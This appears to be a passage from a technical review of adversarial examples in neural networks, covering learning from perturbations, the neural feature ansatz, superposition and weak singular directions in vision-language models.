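A second paper by Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (2024), drops most of these assumptions and instead assumes a very wide network that trains lazily.

| | Nearly perpendicular inputs | Wide networks |
|---|---|---|
| Training inputs | Nearly perpendicular | Any |
| Perturbation | Computed from the linear boundary | One step along the network's own gradient |
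| Perturbation length | At most of order √(d/n) | Any |
| Training time | Unlimited | Any |
| Loss | Exponential or logistic | Any differentiable loss that never rises with the margin |
| Activation | Leaky ReLU | ReLU or leaky ReLU |
| Biases | No | Yes |
| Width | Any | At least of order d² times the squared training time, for the loss −y f(x) |

With the loss −y f(x), which pushes every example equally hard throughout training, the gradient after training time T is

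g(x) = (T/n) Σₖ yₖ Φ(x, xₖ) xₖ + ξ.

For a ReLU, Φ(x, xₖ) is the probability that a randomly initialised neuron is active on both x and xₖ. The sum is the learned part of the gradient. One can calculate its coefficients in advance because so few neurons switch during training. Training examples similar to x get more weight. The remainder ξ, which includes the initial part, has length of order 1 up to logarithmic factors, while the learned part can reach order T√d.

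This seems to contradict the theorem of Wang and colleagues, in which the starting weights dominate the gradient after lazy training, but the analysis here allows more total learning. In the units of Wang and colleagues, a weight vector can move by up to about Td/√m here, compared with C₀/√m in their theorem. The learned part can match the initial part when C₀ reaches √(2d), and Td can be much larger than that. The required width still keeps every shift tiny relative to the starting vector.

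When the learned part is this long, the outputs can be of order Td. The gradient of the logistic loss becomes small once the outputs reach a few units, so in practice the learned part may stay much shorter. Still, the theorem shows that a perturbation can consist mostly of labelled training data even if no individual weight vector has turned noticeably towards a feature.

Both networks' predictions for z depend on weighted sums of the inner products yₖ xₖ·z, but the weights differ. The original network gives more weight to training examples similar to z, whereas the new network's weights are averages over all the perturbations. Kumano and colleagues prove that the networks make the same prediction for z if both sums are far enough from zero and have the same sign. This is likely when most of the inner products have the same sign, and may fail when half are positive and half negative. More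 input dimensions help consistently, while longer training, larger perturbations and more examples help only up to a point.

The experiments used much narrower networks than the theorem requires. One experiment used networks with 100 neurons and 1,000 training inputs, each of length about 10, drawn from two Gaussian classes in 100 dimensions. The new network trained only on the perturbations, which had length 0.01. Its accuracy on the clean data rose with the input dimension, and a width of about 100 was enough for stable agreement. Further tests involved distinguishing handwritten 1s from 2s and T-shirts from ankle boots.

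### Learnable perturbations from untrained networks

Perturbations can be easy to learn from even if the original network is untrained. In *Adversarial Noises Are Linearly Separable for (Nearly) Random Neural Networks*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2023) paired each example's true label with a one-step perturbation that raises the loss on that label. They proved that for a random two-layer ReLU network, with high probability, a linear classifier can recover every label from the perturbations alone.

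The reason is that a random network's input gradients g(x) share a direction h, the sum of aⱼwⱼ over all neurons. With weight vectors of length about 1, output weights of variance 1/m and half of the neurons active, the inner product g(x)·h is about 1/2. In a simplified calculation that treats neurons as active at random, its standard deviation is about 0.05 when m = d = 1,000, so it is positive for practically every input. The attack steps along −y g(x), which has a negative inner product with h if y = +1 and a positive one if y = −1. A classifier along −h therefore recovers all the labels.

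The attacker encodes the label in the perturbation by using it to choose the sign of the step. The proof makes no assumption about how the labels relate to the inputs, so the labels could be random. Zhang and colleagues extend the result to networks whose weights stay close to their starting values while fitting the training data.

For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 at a low learning rate, a linear classifier fitted the perturbations perfectly from initialization to the end of training, although no linear classifier could fit the images well. The classifier also worked on perturbations of test images. For two-layer convolutional networks, the perturbations were almost perfectly linearly separable even at a width of 4. When the ResNet-18 was trained at a learning rate 100 times higher, the perturbations became less separable, but a linear classifier still fitted them better than the original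 images.

These classifiers were tested on new perturbations, whereas Ilyas and colleagues tested theirs on clean images. For an untrained network, the two tests should give very different results. The inner product h·x has a correlation of about 0.71 with the output of a random ReLU network without biases, so a classifier along h agrees with that network on about 75% of inputs, averaged over random networks. But the network's predictions are random, so the classifier matches the true labels half the time on average.

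Success on clean images is therefore better evidence, since it requires information about the true labels, but it doesn't show that this information makes up much of each perturbation. Suppose two classes in 10,000 dimensions have means μ and −μ of length 50, and the inputs have length 100. Suppose also that the original network's gradient has an initial part of length 0.71, from the random initialization, and a learned part of length 0.07 along μ. The initial part then accounts for 99% of the gradient's squared length. A linear classifier is trained on perturbations towards random targets, with one gradient step from zero. Its weights move along the average gradient, in which the initial part has length about 0.5 and the learned part still has length 0.07. On a clean input, the learned part contributes about 3.5 with the correct sign, and the initial part only about 0.5 with a random sign.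 The new classifier is therefore almost always right, even though each perturbation is almost entirely random.

### Whether the patterns count as features

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* that a real feature should be useful for more than one kind of learning. They used another construction from Ilyas and colleagues, which changes an unrelated image until an ordinary classifier represents it internally in almost the same way as a chosen training image. The result looks like the unrelated image but contains the non-robust features of the chosen one. Using an adversarially trained classifier instead gives a "robust" version of the data set.

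They then trained networks on each version using supervised learning and three methods that learn without labels: contrastive learning, which matches altered copies of the same image; masked image modelling, which fills in missing patches; and diffusion, which removes added noise. To measure what each network had learned, they fitted a linear classifier to its internal representation and divided the classifier's accuracy by the accuracy obtained when the same method was trained on natural images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four ratios was 0.307 for non-robust features and 0.791 for robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the lowest ratios were 0.134 and 0.672.

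Li, Wang and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of learning. The measurements support the narrower conclusion that methods without labels mostly fail to learn these patterns. Learning a faint pattern does little to reduce the error of a method that reconstructs pixels, however well the pattern predicts the class. A feature direction only has to carry information about the label, so a faint pattern that predicts the class still counts as one. Tsilivis and Kempe's kernel analysis, which did not train any network on perturbations, also found functions that predicted the labels of held-out images but failed under attack.

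The transfer results are a stronger challenge to the original account. Adversarial examples transferred well between three supervised architectures, but poorly between supervised and contrastive networks with the same ResNet-50 architecture. If perturbations exploit patterns in the images themselves, it is unclear why networks that classify the same images well do not share the weakness. The training method may determine which of these patterns a network uses.

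Li, Wang and colleagues also question the finding by Ilyas and colleagues that removing non-robust features from the data is enough to make a network robust. Supervised networks trained on a version of CIFAR-10 built to exclude these features kept only about 12% accuracy under AutoAttack, a demanding combination of attacks, with perturbations limited to 4/255 in l-infinity norm. Some of the fragility must come from the network or its training, unless the dataset still contains non-robust features.

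## Measurements inside trained networks: do the weak directions match the learned features?

Training a new network on perturbations shows only indirectly which directions the perturbations contain. Researchers can also compare the directions in which a trained network is fragile with its weights, its internal representations or the target function.

### The average outer product of input gradients

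To summarise a network's gradients over a whole data set, take the gradient g(xᵢ) at each of n inputs and average its outer product with itself:

G = (1/n) Σᵢ g(xᵢ) g(xᵢ)ᵀ,

where ᵀ marks the transpose. This d-by-d matrix is the average gradient outer product. For any direction z of length 1, zᵀGz is the average of (g(xᵢ)·z)², which measures how strongly a short step along z changes the output. The diagonal of G therefore gives the network's sensitivity to each input coordinate. Its leading eigenvector is, to first order, the best universal perturbation, which Dohmatob and Bietti calculated for their quadratic model.

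In a two-layer network, let W be the m-by-d matrix whose rows are the weight vectors. The formula for the input gradient then becomes g(x) = Wᵀv(x), where v(x) has the entries aⱼ s′(wⱼ·x + bⱼ). Averaging the outer products gives

G = WᵀMW,

where the entry of M for neurons j and k is aⱼaₖ times the average product of their derivatives. With a ReLU, this average is the fraction of inputs on which both neurons are active.

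Every input gradient is a weighted sum of the rows of W, so every steepest-ascent perturbation lies in the span of the first-layer weights, both before and after training. If W has d independent rows, as it normally does in a network with 1,000 neurons and 784 inputs, this span is the whole input space and does not restrict the perturbation. The span is informative only if the network has few neurons or if training has concentrated the weights in a few directions.

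### The neural feature ansatz

In *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022) compared G with WᵀW, the simpler matrix obtained by replacing M with the identity. WᵀW shows which input directions have the largest first-layer weights, regardless of how the output layer uses them. They conjectured that the two matrices are proportional in a trained network, and called this the neural feature ansatz. For a deeper layer, the conjecture uses gradients with respect to that layer's input.

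On four tasks with photographs of faces, the correlation between the two matrices in the first layer ranged from 0.970 (detecting neckties) to 0.998 (detecting smiles). Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained networks with five hidden layers of 1,024 neurons each on 121 tabular classification tasks, and the median correlation was above 0.85.

To isolate the learned part of the weights, the tabular experiments started the first layer near zero and subtracted the starting weights before computing WᵀW. G was still computed from the complete network, so the high correlation shows that the gradients followed the changes made in training, but only for networks whose initial first-layer weights were small.

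Radhakrishnan and colleagues also tested whether a network relies on the pixels where its gradients are largest. A network trained to detect lipstick was right on 90.79% of test images, but the diagonal of G was largest around the eyes. Replacing everyone's lips with those of one person lowered accuracy by only 3.66 percentage points, while replacing the eyes lowered it by 27.22 points, to slightly above chance. The network did rely on the pixels with the largest gradients, although a person would have expected it to rely on others.

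The match can also develop late. In another experiment, 553 photographs of planes and trucks each had a small star in one corner, and the star's colour gave the class. The network fitted almost all of its training images while its test accuracy was still about 80%. With more training, G put more weight on the star's pixels and test accuracy rose to 99.38%.

The journal version, *Mechanism for feature learning in neural networks* (2024), reports that G also captures the features learned by convolutional networks, recurrent networks and transformer-based language models.

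### Later tests of the ansatz

The ansatz is now usually stated with a power of G instead of G itself. A two-layer linear network shows why. Its gradient is Wᵀa at every input, where a is the vector of output weights, so G = WᵀaaᵀW. If the layers are balanced, meaning that WWᵀ = aaᵀ, then G = (WᵀW)², and WᵀW is the square root of G. Gradient flow preserves this balance. *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* (Tansley, Massart and Cartis, 2025) extends the result to linear networks with L layers, where the power is 1/L, and proves that weight decay brings unbalanced networks to the same relation over time.

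With ReLUs, the ansatz can fail even if the network fits its target perfectly. Tansley and colleagues give the example s(x₁) + s(x₂), with inputs spread evenly over the four quadrants. A network with the weight vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) computes this function exactly, and its WᵀW is the identity. But both neurons are active together on a quarter of the inputs, so G has entries of 1/2 on the diagonal and 1/4 off it, and no power of G is proportional to the identity. Adding a third neuron with weight vector (1, 1) and output weight zero makes WᵀW proportional to G without changing the function. Whether the ansatz holds therefore depends on how the network represents the function as well as on the directions in which the function is sensitive.

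*Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) uses the square root of G and notes that the cosine is typically high but below 1 and depends on the starting weights, architecture, data and training procedure. *K-Inverse-RFM* (2026) still assumes the ansatz, but states it as a high correlation.

Two papers look for the reason behind the match. Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Learning as Alignment*, found that it is driven by a centred correlation, which uses the change in the weights since the start of training. Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, call the ansatz an educated guess without a theoretical basis, and derive an alternative from the conditions that hold when training has converged. For a two-layer network with weight decay of strength λ, setting the total update of each weight vector to zero gives

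WᵀW = (1/(λn)) Σᵢ |ℓ′(qᵢ)| yᵢ g(xᵢ) xᵢᵀ.

This formula is exact, and it combines each gradient with a training input instead of with itself. If no training input has a component along a direction, the weights along that direction are zero. This agrees with Melamed and colleagues, who found that weight decay removes random weights outside the data.

None of these results compares the gradients with features in the data. *Average gradient outer product as a mechanism for deep neural collapse* (2024) comes closer by citing earlier work in which a learned predictor's G resembles the target function's after surprisingly few examples. Tansley and colleagues trained ReLU networks on a target that depended on only five of 20 input dimensions. The first-layer weights became concentrated in about five directions, and this was clearer with 8,192 examples than with 2,048.

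But a good fit doesn't guarantee that the gradients match. Tansley and colleagues consider the target cos(n²x₁)/n + x₂. With n = 10, the function x₂ is always within 0.1 of the target, but its slope along x₁ is zero while the target's reaches 10.

### What a high cosine shows

Suppose the input gradient g has a cosine of c with some feature direction. The feature then accounts for c² of the gradient's squared length, and a step along the feature must be 1/c times as long as the steepest step to have the same first-order effect. With a cosine of 0.3, the feature leaves 91% of the squared length unexplained, but an attacker who knew only the feature would need a step just 3.3 times as long as the steepest step, compared with about 28 times for a typical random direction in 784 dimensions.

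A network can be robust even when its gradient has a high cosine with a learned feature. The cluster data has 100 perpendicular centres, half in each class. In the robust network with one neuron per centre, the gradient at a centre points exactly along that centre, so the cosine is 1. In the fragile averaging network, the gradient has a cosine of at most 0.14 with any one centre, but it can align perfectly with the signed sum of all the centres. The cosine therefore depends on which direction we choose as the feature.

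The neural feature ansatz has the same limitation. For the robust network, WᵀW and G are exactly proportional. For the averaging network on noisy inputs, their cosine similarity is about 0.83, or 0.93 with the square root of G. All of these results would count as support for the ansatz, but none of them shows how far the inputs are from the decision boundary.

Cosines between matrices also need a suitable baseline. Neither WᵀW nor G can have a negative eigenvalue, so their cosine is never negative, and taking a root of G makes its eigenvalues more equal. In a very wide, untrained ReLU network with 784 Gaussian inputs, the cosine between WᵀW and G is about 0.07, but the cosine between WᵀW and the square root of G is about 0.7. Tansley and colleagues used the fifth root of G for a network with five linear layers and found that the cosine was already 0.915 before training and rose to 1.000.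 In the ReLU counterexample above, the cosine with the square root is 0.97 even though the ansatz is false.

The cosine between two matrices can be high even if they share only one strong direction. For example, if two matrices share an eigenvector with eigenvalue 10, and each has five other eigenvectors with eigenvalue 1 that are unrelated to the other matrix's five, their cosine is still 0.95. A high cosine is therefore good evidence that the leading directions match, but weak evidence that the others do.

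### Features that share dimensions

The features discussed so far have mostly been perpendicular. But a layer can represent more features than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. The feature directions then can't all be perpendicular, so activating one feature partly activates others. A network can still work well if only a few features are present in any ordinary input.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that these overlaps are a major cause of adversarial examples, and possibly the main one. They use a toy network that compresses 100 features into 20 hidden units and then tries to reconstruct them. Each feature j has a vector vⱼ with 20 coordinates, and output i is

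s(Σⱼ (vᵢ·vⱼ) xⱼ + bᵢ).

When this output is active, its gradient with respect to input j is the overlap vᵢ·vⱼ. If all 100 vectors had length 1 and were spread evenly over the 20 dimensions, the squared overlaps for each output would add up to 5. The feature itself would contribute only 1, so 80% of the gradient's squared length would lie on other features. The overlap with each other feature would be about 0.2, which a negative bias can easily suppress when few features are active, but an attacker can change all the features at once.

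Gorton and Lewis trained 30 of these models, varying the probability that a feature is present from 1.0 down to 0.1. Rarer features led to more superposition, measured as the number of features represented per hidden dimension. Vulnerability rose with superposition, apart from a dip where the features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. The attack added a little noise to the input and then took one gradient step, making a total change about 10% as long as the average input.

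They then retrained the models on an equal mixture of clean and adversarial examples, which reduced superposition. In the pair of models they examined closely, the ordinary one had about twice as much overlap between features as the robust one. But adversarially trained models were often more robust than their level of superposition would predict, so the arrangement of the features must matter as well as their number.

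The evidence from larger networks is less direct, because nobody knows the true features of an image classifier. Gorton and Lewis fitted sparse autoencoders to ResNet18 networks trained on ImageNet with different amounts of adversarial training. A sparse autoencoder approximates a layer's activity as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. With the same number of directions per input, the autoencoders reconstructed the more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis interpret this as less superposition and cannot think of another explanation. However, the activity of robust networks may instead vary along fewer directions, which would make it easier to reconstruct whether or not those directions overlap.

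They also counted how many dictionary directions were active. In the last stage of an ordinary ResNet18, a multi-step attack raised the average from 126 to 351, as one would expect if attacks work by activating many overlapping features. A one-step attack raised it only to 128.

### Predicting the attack from the feature geometry

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) uses feature geometry to predict the attack. In its toy task, each input coordinate holds evidence for one of k classes, and the correct class has the most total evidence. A two-layer linear network compresses the input into fewer than k dimensions, then computes a score for each class. After training, evidence for class c moves the hidden representation along roughly the same vector w_c that the output layer uses to compute that class's score.

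By the Cauchy–Schwarz argument, the best perturbation for raising class t above class s changes each input for class c in proportion to

w_c·(w_t − w_s).

For example, let three classes share two dimensions, with w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0, 1). If w₃ is the unit vector along (1, 1), its product with w₂ − w₁ is zero, so an attack from class 1 to class 2 does not change the evidence for class 3. If w₃ is the unit vector along (1, −1), the product is −√2, so the attack also reduces the evidence for class 3.

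Perturbations found by projected gradient descent had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 with the predicted direction for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. These values are weaker evidence of feature overlap than they seem, because in a linear network the predicted direction is the difference between two input gradients, which a gradient attack should find whether or not the features overlap.

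The experiments that vary the overlap are more convincing. When the hidden layer had one dimension per class, the classes became perpendicular and all 1,000 attacks failed. An attack counted as successful only if the correct class, recomputed from the perturbed input, stayed the same. With two hidden dimensions, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% for two classes to 11.1% for eight. When one class vector was forced to stay perpendicular to the rest, attacks between the other classes did not affect its inputs.

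The geometry also explains when attacks transfer. Networks tend to arrange features that often occur together so that they interfere less. In experiments by Stevinson and colleagues, the structure of the data determined which perturbations the networks shared. They trained networks from different random starts on three kinds of data. When the inputs were independent, the features ended up in different arrangements and 5% of attacks transferred. When inputs occurred in correlated pairs, 33% transferred. When correlations linked all the classes in a ring, nearly every network learned the same arrangement up to a rotation, and 98% transferred. A rotation of the hidden layer leaves every product w_c·(w_t − w_s) unchanged, so two such networks have the same best attack.

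### Image classifiers with a bottleneck

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, with a narrow linear layer just before the output. For each successful attack, they measured how strongly the perturbation pushed the input towards each class and compared this with the products w_c·(w_t − w_s). They left out the source and target classes because including them would have inflated the correlation. They also repeated the test with two other architectures. The table gives the results for CIFAR-10, with accuracies in per cent.

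| Dimensions before the output | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation, vision transformer | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| Correlation, ResNet-50 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| Correlation, MLP-Mixer | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Clean accuracy, vision transformer | 57.6 | 78.2 | 87.5 | 89.1 |
| Accuracy under attack, vision transformer | 11.5 | 12.9 | 13.4 | 13.8 |

The arrangement of the class vectors suggests which other classes an attack will affect. For example, an attack that changed a network's classification of an image from truck to car also raised the score for ships and lowered the score for horses, as expected from the class vectors. Visually similar classes, such as cats and dogs, had vectors that lay close together, and the arrangement was similar across networks trained on the same images from different random starts.

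Part of the correlation probably follows from the bottleneck. To first order, the push towards class c is the inner product of w_c with the change in the hidden representation. In two dimensions, the representation has few ways to move from one class's region to another's except roughly along w_t − w_s, so a high correlation is hard to avoid. In ten dimensions, it has much more freedom to move in other directions.

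The last row of the table is a bigger problem for superposition as a general explanation. With ten dimensions for ten classes, the vision transformer's class vectors barely overlapped and hardly predicted the attack, yet it was about as fragile as with two dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues present this result as evidence that fragility is not just a lack of capacity. It also suggests that overlap between the class vectors was not the main cause of fragility in the wider networks, although features in earlier layers may still have overlapped.

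Weight decay can create a bottleneck even in a network with no narrow layer. Increasing it twentyfold reduced the representation's effective dimension from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. But the consistent structure disappeared when Stevinson and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained vision transformer on CIFAR-10. That network made almost no errors, and its class vectors were about equally spaced, in an order that varied with the random start. The stable geometry seems to depend on which classes are hard for a network to tell apart.

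They conclude that superposition is enough to make a network fragile, but they do not claim that it is necessary. They expect it to matter most where capacity is limited.

### Weak singular directions in vision-language models

All of these accounts locate fragility where a network responds strongly. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues (2026), in *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models*, instead studied where it responds weakly. A linear layer stretches or shrinks its inputs by different factors along perpendicular directions, called singular directions. The team measured what share of the squared length of a layer's inputs lay along the ten directions it shrinks most, before and after an attack.

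The study covered Gemma 3, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-1.5, models with 4 to 7 billion parameters that answer questions about images. The attack perturbed 100 ImageNet photographs to make the models' internal representations differ from those of the original images, without targeting any singular direction. In two kinds of layer in the feed-forward blocks, the share along the weakest directions rose, while the share along the strongest ones stayed the same or fell. Attention layers did not show this pattern.

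A second attack deliberately aimed for the weakest directions, and it damaged the models' descriptions more than six existing attacks did. On Qwen2.5-VL, the new attack worked best when it pursued only this goal. Aiming for the strongest directions instead did little damage. The new attack's advantage over the existing ones was large on Qwen2.5-VL, smaller on LLaVA-1.5 and very small on Gemma 3. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues attribute these differences to how many layers have near-zero singular values. That explains the result for Gemma 3, where 12% of layers have singular values below 0.001. It doesn't explain the difference between the other two models, because LLaVA-1.5 has slightly more such layers than Qwen2.5-VL (28% against 25%).

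These results are consistent with G = WᵀMW, even though a step along the weakest singular direction of W would barely change any neuron's response in a two-layer network. They describe the internal representation after an attack, not the direction of the perturbation in the image. The measure divides by the representation's length, so a larger share along the weak directions means a smaller share along the others, and the layer passes on less information about the image. An attack can cause this shift while following the input gradient of the whole model. The study did not compare the perturbations with input gradients or learned features, so it mainly shows a failure that can occur in deep networks but not in two-layer networks, which lack the later layers it requires.

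### More weak directions than gradients

A different difficulty is that Paiton and colleagues found fifty perpendicular directions around each CIFAR-10 image, all with a nearby decision boundary. A perturbation of length 0.5 along any of the first ten directions was enough to fool an ordinarily trained network on every image (with pixel values from 0 to 1).

A locally linear classifier with ten classes could not have fifty such directions. It would have only nine boundaries between the correct class and the others, each with one perpendicular gradient, and a step at right angles to all nine gradients would never reach a boundary. Most of the fifty directions must therefore depend on how the gradients change away from the image. The average gradient outer product could miss these directions because it uses only the gradients at the images.

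The curvature measurements support this. At 50 of the images, the boundary curved considerably more within the subspaces spanned by adversarial directions than within random ones. Adversarial training made the boundary flatter and moved it further from the images, and the training method affected both properties much more than the architecture did. Paiton and colleagues did not compare the fifty directions with features in the data, but they noted that the perturbations became visible to a person from about the twentieth direction in the adversarially trained network, and only after the fiftieth in the ordinary one.
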